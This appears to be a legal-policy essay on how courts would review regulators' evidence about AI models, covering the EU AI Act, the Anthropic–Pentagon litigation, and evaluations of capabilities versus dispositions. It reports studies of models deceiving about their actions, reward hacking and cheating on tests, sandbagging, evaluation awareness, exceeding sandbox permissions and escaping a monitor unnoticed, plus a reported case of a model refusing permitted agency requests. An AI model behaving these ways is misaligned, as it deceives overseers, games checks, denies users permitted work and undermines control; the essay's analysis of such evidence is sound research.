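Suppose another developer trains a model with only 8 × 10²⁴ operations, but better algorithms make it nearly as good as the leading models. The Commission designates it after running a benchmark of 200 tasks. The model solves 60% of them, and the best model solves 65%.

The developer's position is stronger here because no presumption applies and the Commission has to justify its own finding. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 4.8 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the gap. The Commission would argue that the models are effectively equal. The developer would reply that its model did not "match" the leader, and that the Act does not define how close a score must be to count as a match. A larger benchmark would help settle the dispute, and the Commission would be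 wise to run one before it decides.

*Dyson* is of limited help to this developer because Article 51 has no equivalent of the words "during use". It requires only "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", so a court would probably leave the choice of benchmark to the Commission unless it found a manifest error.

The developer could, however, rely on Recital 111, which calls for benchmarks that are "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. Recitals do not bind the Commission the way articles do, but judges use them to interpret articles. If the benchmark consisted of school-style exam questions and the Commission had no evidence that the scores predicted anything dangerous, the developer could argue that the tool was not "appropriate".

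The developer should also check whether the Commission considered all the criteria in Annex XIII. The annex requires the Commission to take them into account, and recital 111 describes an "overall assessment". A designation that discussed only the benchmark and ignored, for example, the model's small number of users would be open to the same objection as the titanium dioxide classification. The Commission could still give the benchmark most of the weight. In an FAQ on the AI Act, it says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

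It is harder to say whether the Commission could use the benchmark without first adopting a delegated act. Article 51 requires it to adopt delegated acts to "supplement benchmarks and indicators" when necessary, and Article 52 lets it specify the criteria in Annex XIII through such acts. A developer would therefore cite the Meta and TikTok rulings on how the Commission counted users.

The Meta and TikTok rulings apply less directly to a benchmark, because Annex XIII already lets the Commission consider benchmark results when it designates a model, whereas every supervisory fee depended on the counting method. The Commission probably would not need a delegated act to use the 200 tasks as one piece of evidence about one model. But if it announced that every model scoring 60% or more would be in the class, it would in effect be creating a second threshold alongside the 10²⁵ compute threshold,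 and those rulings would be a serious problem.

A harder case would arise if the Commission designated three models in a row using the same tasks and 60% cutoff without announcing a rule. The fourth developer could then argue that a rule existed anyway. A delegated act would remove the doubt, but Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. By then the models may have improved enough to make the benchmark too easy. The delegated act could instead set out how the Commission will choose and replace tasks, so that each update does not require a new act.

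### Is "systemic risk" too uncertain a concept?

In finance, systemic risk usually means that trouble at one institution could spread and bring down others. The AI Act defines the term much more broadly. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services built on the models.

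This definition does not specify how likely or how large the harm must be. It is also somewhat circular, because systemic risk has to come from high-impact capabilities, but under recital 111 a model with those capabilities should be considered to present systemic risk. The definition therefore gives developers very little guidance about which harms they have to prevent.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains systemic risk as large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. This explanation is easy to understand, but it doesn't specify how large the harm must be. Recital 110 of the Act is more useful because it gives examples, including help with chemical or biological weapons and control problems "relating to alignment with human intent".

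The uncertainty matters little for classification, because a developer can calculate whether training its model took more than 10²⁵ operations. EU judges have also tolerated general wording, as when they rejected Zalando's complaint about how to count users. The uncertainty matters more when a developer is fined for failing to reduce a systemic risk, because the developer needs to have known which risk it was supposed to reduce.

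### Challenging a fine over deception

In a hypothetical case, the AI Office tests a model and finds that it gave false accounts of its own actions in 12% of runs. The Commission concludes that the developer negligently failed to deal with a systemic risk and that it did not document its adversarial testing. It fines the developer €300 million, the maximum for a company with €10 billion in turnover.

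The developer would first argue that deception is not a systemic risk, because the definition refers to capabilities and does not mention tendencies. It would add that weak models also give false accounts of what they have done, so the risk is not "specific" to the most advanced ones. The Commission would answer that lying becomes a large-scale danger only when a model is capable enough to do serious damage and hide it. It would also cite recital 110, which shows that legislators had problems of control in mind. The Commission's reading seems better, but it requires the Commission to connect the lying to something harmful that this particular model can do.

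*Tetra Laval* would help the developer at that point. The Commission has to predict that a model that made false statements in a test would also lie outside it, that the lies would conceal something important, and that nobody would catch them in time to prevent large-scale harm. The Court of Justice expects especially good evidence for such a long chain of predictions. The Commission would cite *Pfizer*, but that case was about preventing harm, and a fine is a punishment. In competition cases, EU courts give a company the benefit of any doubt about whether it committed the infringement, and they would probably do the same here.

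Proving negligence would be another obstacle for the Commission. If the developer had run the best available deception tests and found nothing, the Commission would struggle to call it careless merely because the AI Office later designed a better test. The Commission would have a much easier case if the developer's own staff had reported the lying and managers had released the model anyway. It would then be punishing that decision, so the exact rate of lying would matter less.

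The finding about missing documentation does not depend on a prediction and would probably stand even if the judges rejected the deception finding. They could then cut the €300 million fine to an amount suited to the smaller infringement, without sending the case back. They could also raise a fine that was below the maximum, so a developer would take some risk by suing.

### When the Commission judges a developer against the Code of Practice

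Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but Meta has not, as Christoph notes. The Commission could have given such a code "general validity" throughout the EU by an implementing act until the Digital Omnibus removed that power in July 2026. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its assessment. The Omnibus's recitals describe codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and as giving no presumption of conformity.

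A presumption would have meant that a developer following the Code was treated as complying with the Act unless the Commission showed otherwise. Without it, a signatory can still use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can find that inadequate. The Commission would struggle to justify fining a developer for something the Code specifically told developers to do, particularly after assessing the Code as adequate, because following it would be good evidence that the developer was not negligent. But the Code lets developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so it may not give specific instructions on the most contentious questions.

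The Commission can fine a developer only for breaching the Act or failing to comply with a request made under it, so breaking a promise in the Code is not in itself an infringement. If a signatory skipped a promised evaluation, for example, the Commission would have to show that the signatory had also failed to evaluate its model as Article 55 requires. The broken promise would be useful evidence, since the developer had accepted that the evaluation was a sensible way to comply.

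Christoph reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, non-signatories can expect more requests for information, while signatories will receive "increased trust". The additional requests are probably lawful. But if the Commission fined Meta only for departing from the Code, Meta could argue that the Commission had made a voluntary document binding just after the legislature removed the Commission's power to give such codes general validity.

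The Code can also affect the size of a fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider a developer's commitments under the Code, but does not specify whether they should lower or raise the fine. A signatory would argue that having made commitments should lower its fine, and the Commission might reply that breaking them made the infringement worse.

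## What happened when the Pentagon acted on a prediction that an AI developer would sabotage its models?

Two courts reviewed the Pentagon's actions and reached opposite results. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that officials had no factual basis for predicting that Anthropic would sabotage its models, and that they had wanted to punish the company for criticising them. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel action under a statute with a broader definition of risk. Neither court had an evaluation to review, because the dispute concerned what a company might do. The rulings still give some idea of how much evidence judges expect when officials predict hidden misbehaviour.

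### From a contract dispute to a security risk

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The terms covering the Pentagon's use of Claude always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, the Pentagon did not at first treat these limits as a security risk. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and later an agreement worth up to $200 million.

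In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused two days later.

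On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. The law defines that risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage such a system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, or otherwise "subvert" it.

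The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He said the risk had become unacceptable during the negotiations, partly because Anthropic had acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

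### The government's case for deference

Soldiers can take a rifle apart to check that it meets the specification, but nobody can do that with a frontier model. James Harlow, for the Justice Department, made this comparison at a July hearing, which Parloff (2026) followed live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. Each new version of a model gives its developer another opportunity to add restrictions without disclosing them. Testing only partly addresses this worry, because testers see only how a model responds to the prompts they try. If a hidden restriction first appeared in combat, people could die, so officials have good reason not to wait for proof.

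Harlow said the government was not relying on a mere loss of trust. He pointed to several facts that he thought added up to more than the sum of their parts:

- Anthropic had refused to permit all lawful uses;
- one of its executives had questioned the use of its technology in a military operation, which worried the contractor who heard the question;
- the company had taken private negotiations to the press;
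- in 2025 Claude had refused some permitted requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

He also argued that constitutionally protected speech can still be evidence of intent. Michael added in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. A commander could reasonably object to that arrangement.

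The government concluded that predicting supply chain risk was within the Pentagon's special expertise, so judges should be "most deferential", as the Supreme Court had been about nuclear waste in *Baltimore Gas*. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) later made a more modest argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed the Pentagon could do, but a much weaker reason to call the supplier a potential saboteur.

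### Why the judge rejected the prediction

Lin accepted that courts owe officials deference on national security. But even with "maximum deference", she found no "articulable basis" for suspecting covert sabotage, meaning no specific facts that made sabotage likely.

Michael's main technical claim was wrong. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The model also does not change by itself. The government stopped defending the claim about interference during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

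Anthropic could in principle sabotage its models, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version, and the Pentagon decides when to install it. The government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a tampered model, and it did not claim that its own audit of Anthropic's software had found anything. The existence of testing therefore helped Anthropic, although no evaluation result was in dispute. An agency that has tested a model and found nothing wrong will need to explain why it still expects problems.

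The remaining question was trust, and Lin saw no reason to infer secret sabotage from open disagreement. The executive had asked a question and done nothing to stop the operation, and Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to it. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, had argued at the hearing that a real saboteur would promise anything and then do the damage secretly.

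Lin also compared the prediction with how officials behaved. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. By April the White House was discussing joint work on Anthropic's Mythos model, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

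The work on Mythos is weaker evidence than the email. Officials might sensibly trust a company to help find software flaws but not to supply a battlefield system, though the government offered no evidence that they reasoned this way. The email is harder to explain because the government also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. If officials believed that, a contract would not have protected them.

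### Retaliation and lack of notice

To prove First Amendment retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. Much of the evidence of motive came from officials. Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael's memo listed the company's public statements among the reasons the risk had grown. The record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the press.

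The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private, and it could not. It also asked for the more lenient test that courts apply when the government disciplines its own employees or contractors. Lin held that this test did not cover a ban that reached far beyond the government's own contracts, and that Anthropic would win even if it applied.

The evidence of retaliation makes this case a poor guide to how a court would treat a more careful agency. If officials had investigated first and written in neutral language, Anthropic would have found it much harder to win.

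The due process ruling depends less on motive. Lin applied the *Mathews* test. A disparaging government label triggers due process only if it also takes away a legal right, here the right to compete for government contracts. Nine days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had held in *Hesai* that officials should have given a company notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply before labelling it a "Chinese military company". Lin saw no reason to treat Anthropic differently.

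Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. The government showed no emergency that justified withholding it until then, and it could not credibly claim secrecy after filing its whole record on the public docket. With advance notice, Anthropic could readily have corrected the mistake about its access to deployed models. Notice might also help a developer whose model is suspected of deception clear up a similar misunderstanding, such as testers mistaking a software fault for a lie.

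### Breach of the statute and arbitrary reasons

Lin held that § 3252 covers covert acts and hacking, and that openly insisting on contract terms is neither. Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law required. He had to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and to tell Congress which alternatives he had considered. He asserted that none was available, but neither the record nor his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed any. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

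The government called these errors harmless. Lin disagreed, because Hegseth might have decided differently with fuller information. The government also conceded that no statute authorised his order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

Lin applied the *State Farm* test for arbitrariness and found the Pentagon's reasons implausible and contrary to the evidence. She also found signs of pretext, meaning that the stated reason was not the real one. Michael finished his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Michael warned in a declaration of 17 March that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from updates. Lin relied on *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court refused to accept a contrived reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. An agency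 with weak evidence about an AI model could avoid signs of pretext like these by investigating before it announced a decision.

### What Anthropic lost and what it won

Anthropic lost its claim that the president exceeded his constitutional powers, because it had not shown that he clearly lacked the authority to give the order. It lost all its claims against a few bodies that had taken no part, including the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve Board. It also lost a claim under the Administrative Procedure Act against five agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, because the evidence did not show that their actions against Anthropic were final.

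Lin decided to set aside the designation and Hegseth's directive and to issue a permanent injunction, with the details to follow in a separate order. The government wanted the designation to stay in force while the Pentagon reconsidered it. The D.C. Circuit had allowed that in *Hesai*, where the errors were only procedural, but Lin refused because the Pentagon had also violated the statute's substantive requirements. Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals* (2026) reports that she also denied the government a seven-day delay. The Pentagon could still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

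### The opposite result in Washington

Hegseth had made a second designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security. Companies must challenge these designations directly in the D.C. Circuit. In April, the court refused to suspend this one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September, it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, finding no violation of the statute or the Constitution.

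The definition in § 3252 refers to an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system, while § 4713 refers to "any person" who may "manipulate" one. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. The majority did not require bad motives, because the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

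On that reading, officials hardly need to predict sabotage, because a supplier that openly enforces limits on its product may already qualify. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception.

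The different wording explains part of the conflict between the two courts. They also disagreed about deference. The D.C. Circuit majority called for "more deference" to national security assessments, while Lin examined whether officials had acted as if they believed their own assessments. Anyone drafting an AI statute can control its wording more easily than how much courts will defer. A law that defines a risk by what a developer or model does will need less proof than one that requires hostile intent, but it will also cover more companies that have done nothing underhanded.

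Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that it would probably grant the request.

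In the California case, the government had appealed an earlier, temporary injunction to the Ninth Circuit in April, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. There is no known notice of appeal against Lin's August judgment. Her ruling removes only the § 3252 designation, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude under § 4713 unless the D.C. Circuit changes its mind.

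## Are findings about a model's dispositions harder to defend than findings about its capabilities?

Findings about a model's dispositions are usually harder to defend than findings about its capabilities, but mostly because of how people write the rules. A rule would be easy to attack if it let an official decide whether a model is "deceptive" or "too good at hacking". Even if the law spells out the test in both cases, the disposition finding is somewhat harder to defend, because a model's conduct depends heavily on its situation and may change when the model detects signs of a test.

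### Why a disposition takes more proving

AI evaluations have hardly reached the courts, so the legal case against disposition findings has to be inferred from rulings on other subjects. That case starts with the different amounts of evidence the two kinds of finding need. An agency needs only one clean success to show that a model can break into a certain kind of network, and a second tester can check the result by repeating the recorded commands. To show that a model tends to misuse credentials, the agency has to measure how often it does so and choose the situations in which to measure it.

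The choice of test tasks can decide the result. Suppose a model exceeds its permissions in 1% of routine tasks, but in 21% of tasks where something blocks the permitted route. If 10% of the test tasks have a blocked route, the overall rate is 3%. If 40% do, it is 9%. If the legal limit is 5%, the developer could fairly complain that the agency's choice of tasks determined whether the model passed.

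Experiments suggest that real models can vary even more than this. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat then cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. An agency could truthfully report either number as a cheating rate. The agents' history mattered too. When agents worked on a new problem with no record of others' work, the share that cheated again was 70% among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

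Someone also has to interpret the log of an agent's actions and decide what counts as misconduct, whereas a captured flag is simply right or wrong. In its work on cheating, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. A language model classifies each log using that definition, and researchers estimated how much it missed by comparing its classifications with cheating they had found by hand. Because it may miss some cases, AISI presents its results as lower bounds, which can help an agency prove that a model is over a limit but can't help a developer prove that its model is under one.

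Models can also show evaluation awareness, which AISI describes as recognising that they are being evaluated and changing their behaviour as a result. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run cleaner during them, but an AI model can behave this way without anyone programming it to. AISI has built a tool that imitates real-world use to make its tests harder for models to detect.

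A developer could cite *State Farm* if a different set of scenarios would have reversed the result, *Johnson* if the agency had to imagine how people would typically use the model, and *Mathews* if the finding resembled a judgment about honesty. It could also cite Judge Lin's refusal to treat Anthropic's open disagreement with the Pentagon as a sign of future sabotage.

### Dispositions that courts have accepted

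American courts have nevertheless upheld many findings about what someone or something is likely to do, including some under federal drug law. The Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five schedules, partly by their "potential for abuse". That is a prediction about what people will do with a drug, so a chemist can't simply measure it.

In *Grinspoon v. DEA* (1987), a psychiatrist challenged the Drug Enforcement Administration's decision to put MDMA, or ecstasy, in the strictest schedule. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted the DEA's finding that MDMA had a high potential for abuse, a prediction based partly on its similarity to a drug already in that schedule. But the court sent the decision back because the DEA had treated the lack of Food and Drug Administration approval as proof that MDMA had no accepted medical use, and that simple yes-or-no check did not match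 the statute.

The better-known marijuana case is less relevant to dispositions than it may seem. In the D.C. Circuit's *Americans for Safe Access v. Drug Enforcement Admin* (2013), campaigners wanted marijuana moved to a less restrictive schedule. The dispute turned on whether the drug had a "currently accepted medical use", as Judge Edwards explained at the start of the opinion, and not on its potential for abuse. The DEA had a five-part test for accepted use:

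- chemists know the drug's chemistry and can reproduce it;
- there are adequate safety studies;
- adequate and well-controlled studies prove that it works;
- qualified experts accept it;
- the scientific evidence is widely available.

The campaigners had many published studies, but the DEA did not consider them the right kind, and the court upheld its refusal. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit rejected another challenge, noting that it had already "expressly approved" the five-part test.

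"Accepted" is about as loose a word as "deceptive", so the case suggests that published criteria can make a loose term defensible. But the case is weaker support now than it was in 2013, when the judges deferred to the DEA's reading of its own standard. The Supreme Court narrowed that kind of deference in 2019, and in 2024 the Justice Department's own lawyers concluded that the five-part test was too strict.

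Broadcasting law is closer to what an AI regulator would do. The Communications Act lets the Federal Communications Commission consider an applicant's "character" before granting a licence. In 1986 the Commission narrowed this very broad term mainly to whether the applicant was likely to tell it the truth and obey its rules. In 1990 it added felony convictions because it considered a general propensity to obey the law relevant.

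In *Contemporary Media v. FCC* (2000), the D.C. Circuit upheld the Federal Communications Commission's decision to revoke the licences of several radio stations after their owner was convicted of sexually abusing children and his companies misled the Commission about his continuing role. But in *RKO General v. FCC* (1981), the same court accepted only one of the Commission's several reasons for finding a company unfit to keep its Boston television station, which was that the company had not been candid with the Commission during the proceedings. The judges were more willing to infer a tendency from specific, documented conduct than from a collection of looser complaints.

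In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the Supreme Court let psychiatrists testify that a convicted murderer would probably be violent again, although the American Psychiatric Association estimated that such long-term predictions were wrong two times out of three. The justices reasoned that the defendant could cross-examine the psychiatrists and call his own.

An AI developer would point out that these cases concern people, who had acted in the real world and could explain themselves at a hearing. Most evidence about a model's dispositions comes from simulations. The broadcasting cases would therefore help an agency much more if it had logs of real incidents, and had given the developer a proper chance to dispute them, than if it had only a worrying score from a laboratory test.

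### Capability tests go wrong too

A developer that wants its model to stay below a capability threshold has to rely on the model's failed attempts at tasks, which can't rule out that it was holding back. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It also lists as limitations of its analysis the possibilities that those capabilities are stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than the company believes.

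Successes can also mislead. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 logs. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. Some models found published solutions on the internet, and others read the flag from files belonging to the test system. The average was 26.1% when only honest solutions were counted. Explicit rules and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions backfired on four models.

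A hacking score therefore depends partly on a disposition, whether the model follows the rules of the test. An agency would have to decide how to treat passes obtained by cheating. Looking up an answer shows no hacking skill, but taking the flag from the test system arguably does, and a regulator might find that more alarming than the intended solution. Auditors may also disagree about how common cheating is. Kouremetis notes that in an earlier audit, the US standards body NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a well-known set of hacking tasks. NIST itself cautioned that its reviewers could have missed cases, and that its figures show what its tool detected rather than how any model behaves in general.

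SWE-bench Verified shows how a capability test can look objective and still be inaccurate. It gives a model real bugs from open-source software and uses automatic tests to check whether the model has fixed them. In February 2026 OpenAI said that many of the tests it had audited rejected correct solutions, and that models had seen some of the problems in training. An automatic test that rejects a correct solution will do so every time, so a court couldn't discover the error by rerunning it. Faulty tests make a model look weaker than it is, while leaked problems make it look stronger, and there's no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

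Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put this in a simple equation:

$$s = q + \xi + \frac{\varepsilon}{B}$$

Here s is the score, q is the model's true quality, ξ is a systematic bias such as leaked tasks, ε is random noise, and B is how well the benchmark distinguishes between current models. An agency can reduce the noise by running the test more times, but not ξ. As models improve, more of the tasks become too easy to distinguish between them, so B falls and the noise grows. The same test may therefore provide good evidence when an agency adopts its rule but poor evidence two years later.

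Some capability findings are also matters of opinion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. The company said it held this judgment "with some uncertainty". For the next version, 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing some of the test teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model was still below the higher threshold, but called such decisions "a function of vibes" and asked what score would have crossed it, as a developer would if a government made the decision.

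### What the latest figures would prove in court

Anthropic tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox to see whether they use credentials or files from outside it. In the November results, Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

The 39% figure would be strong evidence against Anthropic, because the company designed the test, ran it and published the result. The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small to rank the two newer models. The figure fell from 39% to 3.1% in about five months, so an order that relied on Mythos 5's record would be out of date almost as soon as a court reviewed it. Capabilities also change between versions, but developers rarely release a new flagship that is much worse at hacking. An old finding of high capability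 is therefore more likely than an old finding about dispositions to hold for the new version.

An agency would also have to identify exactly what it tested. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A finding about Mythos might therefore not hold for Fable, which is the one available to all users.

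Cheating rates vary even more between companies. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security startup, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Chance can't explain a gap that wide, and an agency could use it to show that a low rate is achievable. But the tracker would be much less useful near a threshold. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the result couldn't establish whether it met a 5% limit.

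Developers would have other objections to the tracker. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, so a developer couldn't check a score that triggered a legal duty, much as the Houston teachers couldn't check theirs. The company also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It pays for the public ones itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but a customer's rival would still argue that it has a conflict.

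The hardest step would be showing that these test results point to a serious danger. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files, and it deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes in its headline the inference that such a model would also cause trouble where the stakes are higher. The inference has some support, since Faisal cites Anthropic research from August which found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But an agent that is careless with another team's file might not sabotage a power station. An agency would need evidence for this inference too, preferably about the model in question.

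The most awkward figure comes from AISI's tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, AISI, 2026). This alone doesn't prove that the model believed it was being tested or that it behaved any better as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses evidence that comes closer to showing an effect. Using tools that read a model's internal states, Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

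Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of runs and exceeds its permissions in 3% of all runs. The other 4% of runs might contain none of the violations or all of them, so the model's violation rate when it doesn't suspect a test could be anywhere from 0% to 75%. A developer that offered the 3% figure as proof of good conduct would have proved very little about how the model acts when it thinks the work is real.

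Test awareness weakens a developer's reliance on a good score more than an agency's reliance on a bad one, because a model that got a bad score misbehaved even though it may have suspected that someone was watching. The developer might reply that the model thought nobody real would get hurt. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined that excuse in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, after the AISI cybertesting incident. In their replications, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating such conduct as important evidence of misalignment even if the model thought it was in a simulation.

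In the original incident, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the true rate in that set-up was probably between 11% and 35%, so even a few dozen runs can provide good evidence that a rate is well above a limit of 5%. But the set-up included open internet access, which Anthropic says AISI no longer provides as standard in its cyber tests, and the usual safeguards were off. The developer would argue that the figure doesn't apply to the product it sells.

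Another AISI result includes a percentage that would be easy to misquote. Researchers tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox unnoticed by a monitor that checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). But it refused to try in 64% of its test runs. If it refused that often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of all runs there. The 45% is mainly evidence of a capability, while the 64% is evidence of a disposition. If an official cited the 45% to show that the model tends to escape, a competent expert witness could easily expose the mistake.

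Because of problems like these, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release are necessary but can't be the main basis for control, which should rely more on staged release and live monitoring. Records from real use would also be more like the evidence in the broadcasting cases, but they come too late for a rule meant to stop a dangerous release.

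### Three rules for one model

Suppose Congress authorises an agency to impose security duties on dangerous models, and the agency is considering three possible triggers:

- the model solves at least half of a specified set of 200 hacking tasks;
- an official finds the model "disposed to deceive";
- the model exceeds its permissions in more than 5% of 500 runs of a published protocol.

A developer's new model solves 116 of the hacking tasks (58%) and exceeds its permissions in 45 of the 500 runs (9%). Agency staff have read some conversations in which it gave false accounts of its own work. The model would probably trigger the duties under any of the three rules, and the developer sues.

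To defend the hacking rule against an arbitrariness challenge, the agency would have to justify its tasks and its cutoff. After Kouremetis's results, it would also need to check the 116 passes for cheating. If the model had looked up the answers for 17 of them, its score would fall to 99, below the cutoff.

The permissions rule needs the same kind of explanation and a little more. The agency has to justify its mix of scenarios, since a different mix could have produced 3% instead of 9%. It also has to explain why exceeding permissions in a test suggests a danger outside it. *Edison Electric* would help the agency if it had studied the protocol's error and linked the test results to the real world. With 500 independent runs, a model with a true rate of 3.1% would have less than a 1% chance of exceeding the limit by luck, but 25 scenarios repeated 20 times would be equivalent to far fewer than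 500 independent runs.

A finding under the deception rule is much harder for the agency to defend because the rule states no measure. Even if the official is right about the model, the agency can't easily show that it would have treated a rival's model the same way. It would have to build each case from scratch, and a court could reverse the finding because the official overlooked an important conversation. Judges might still defer to a well-reasoned finding.

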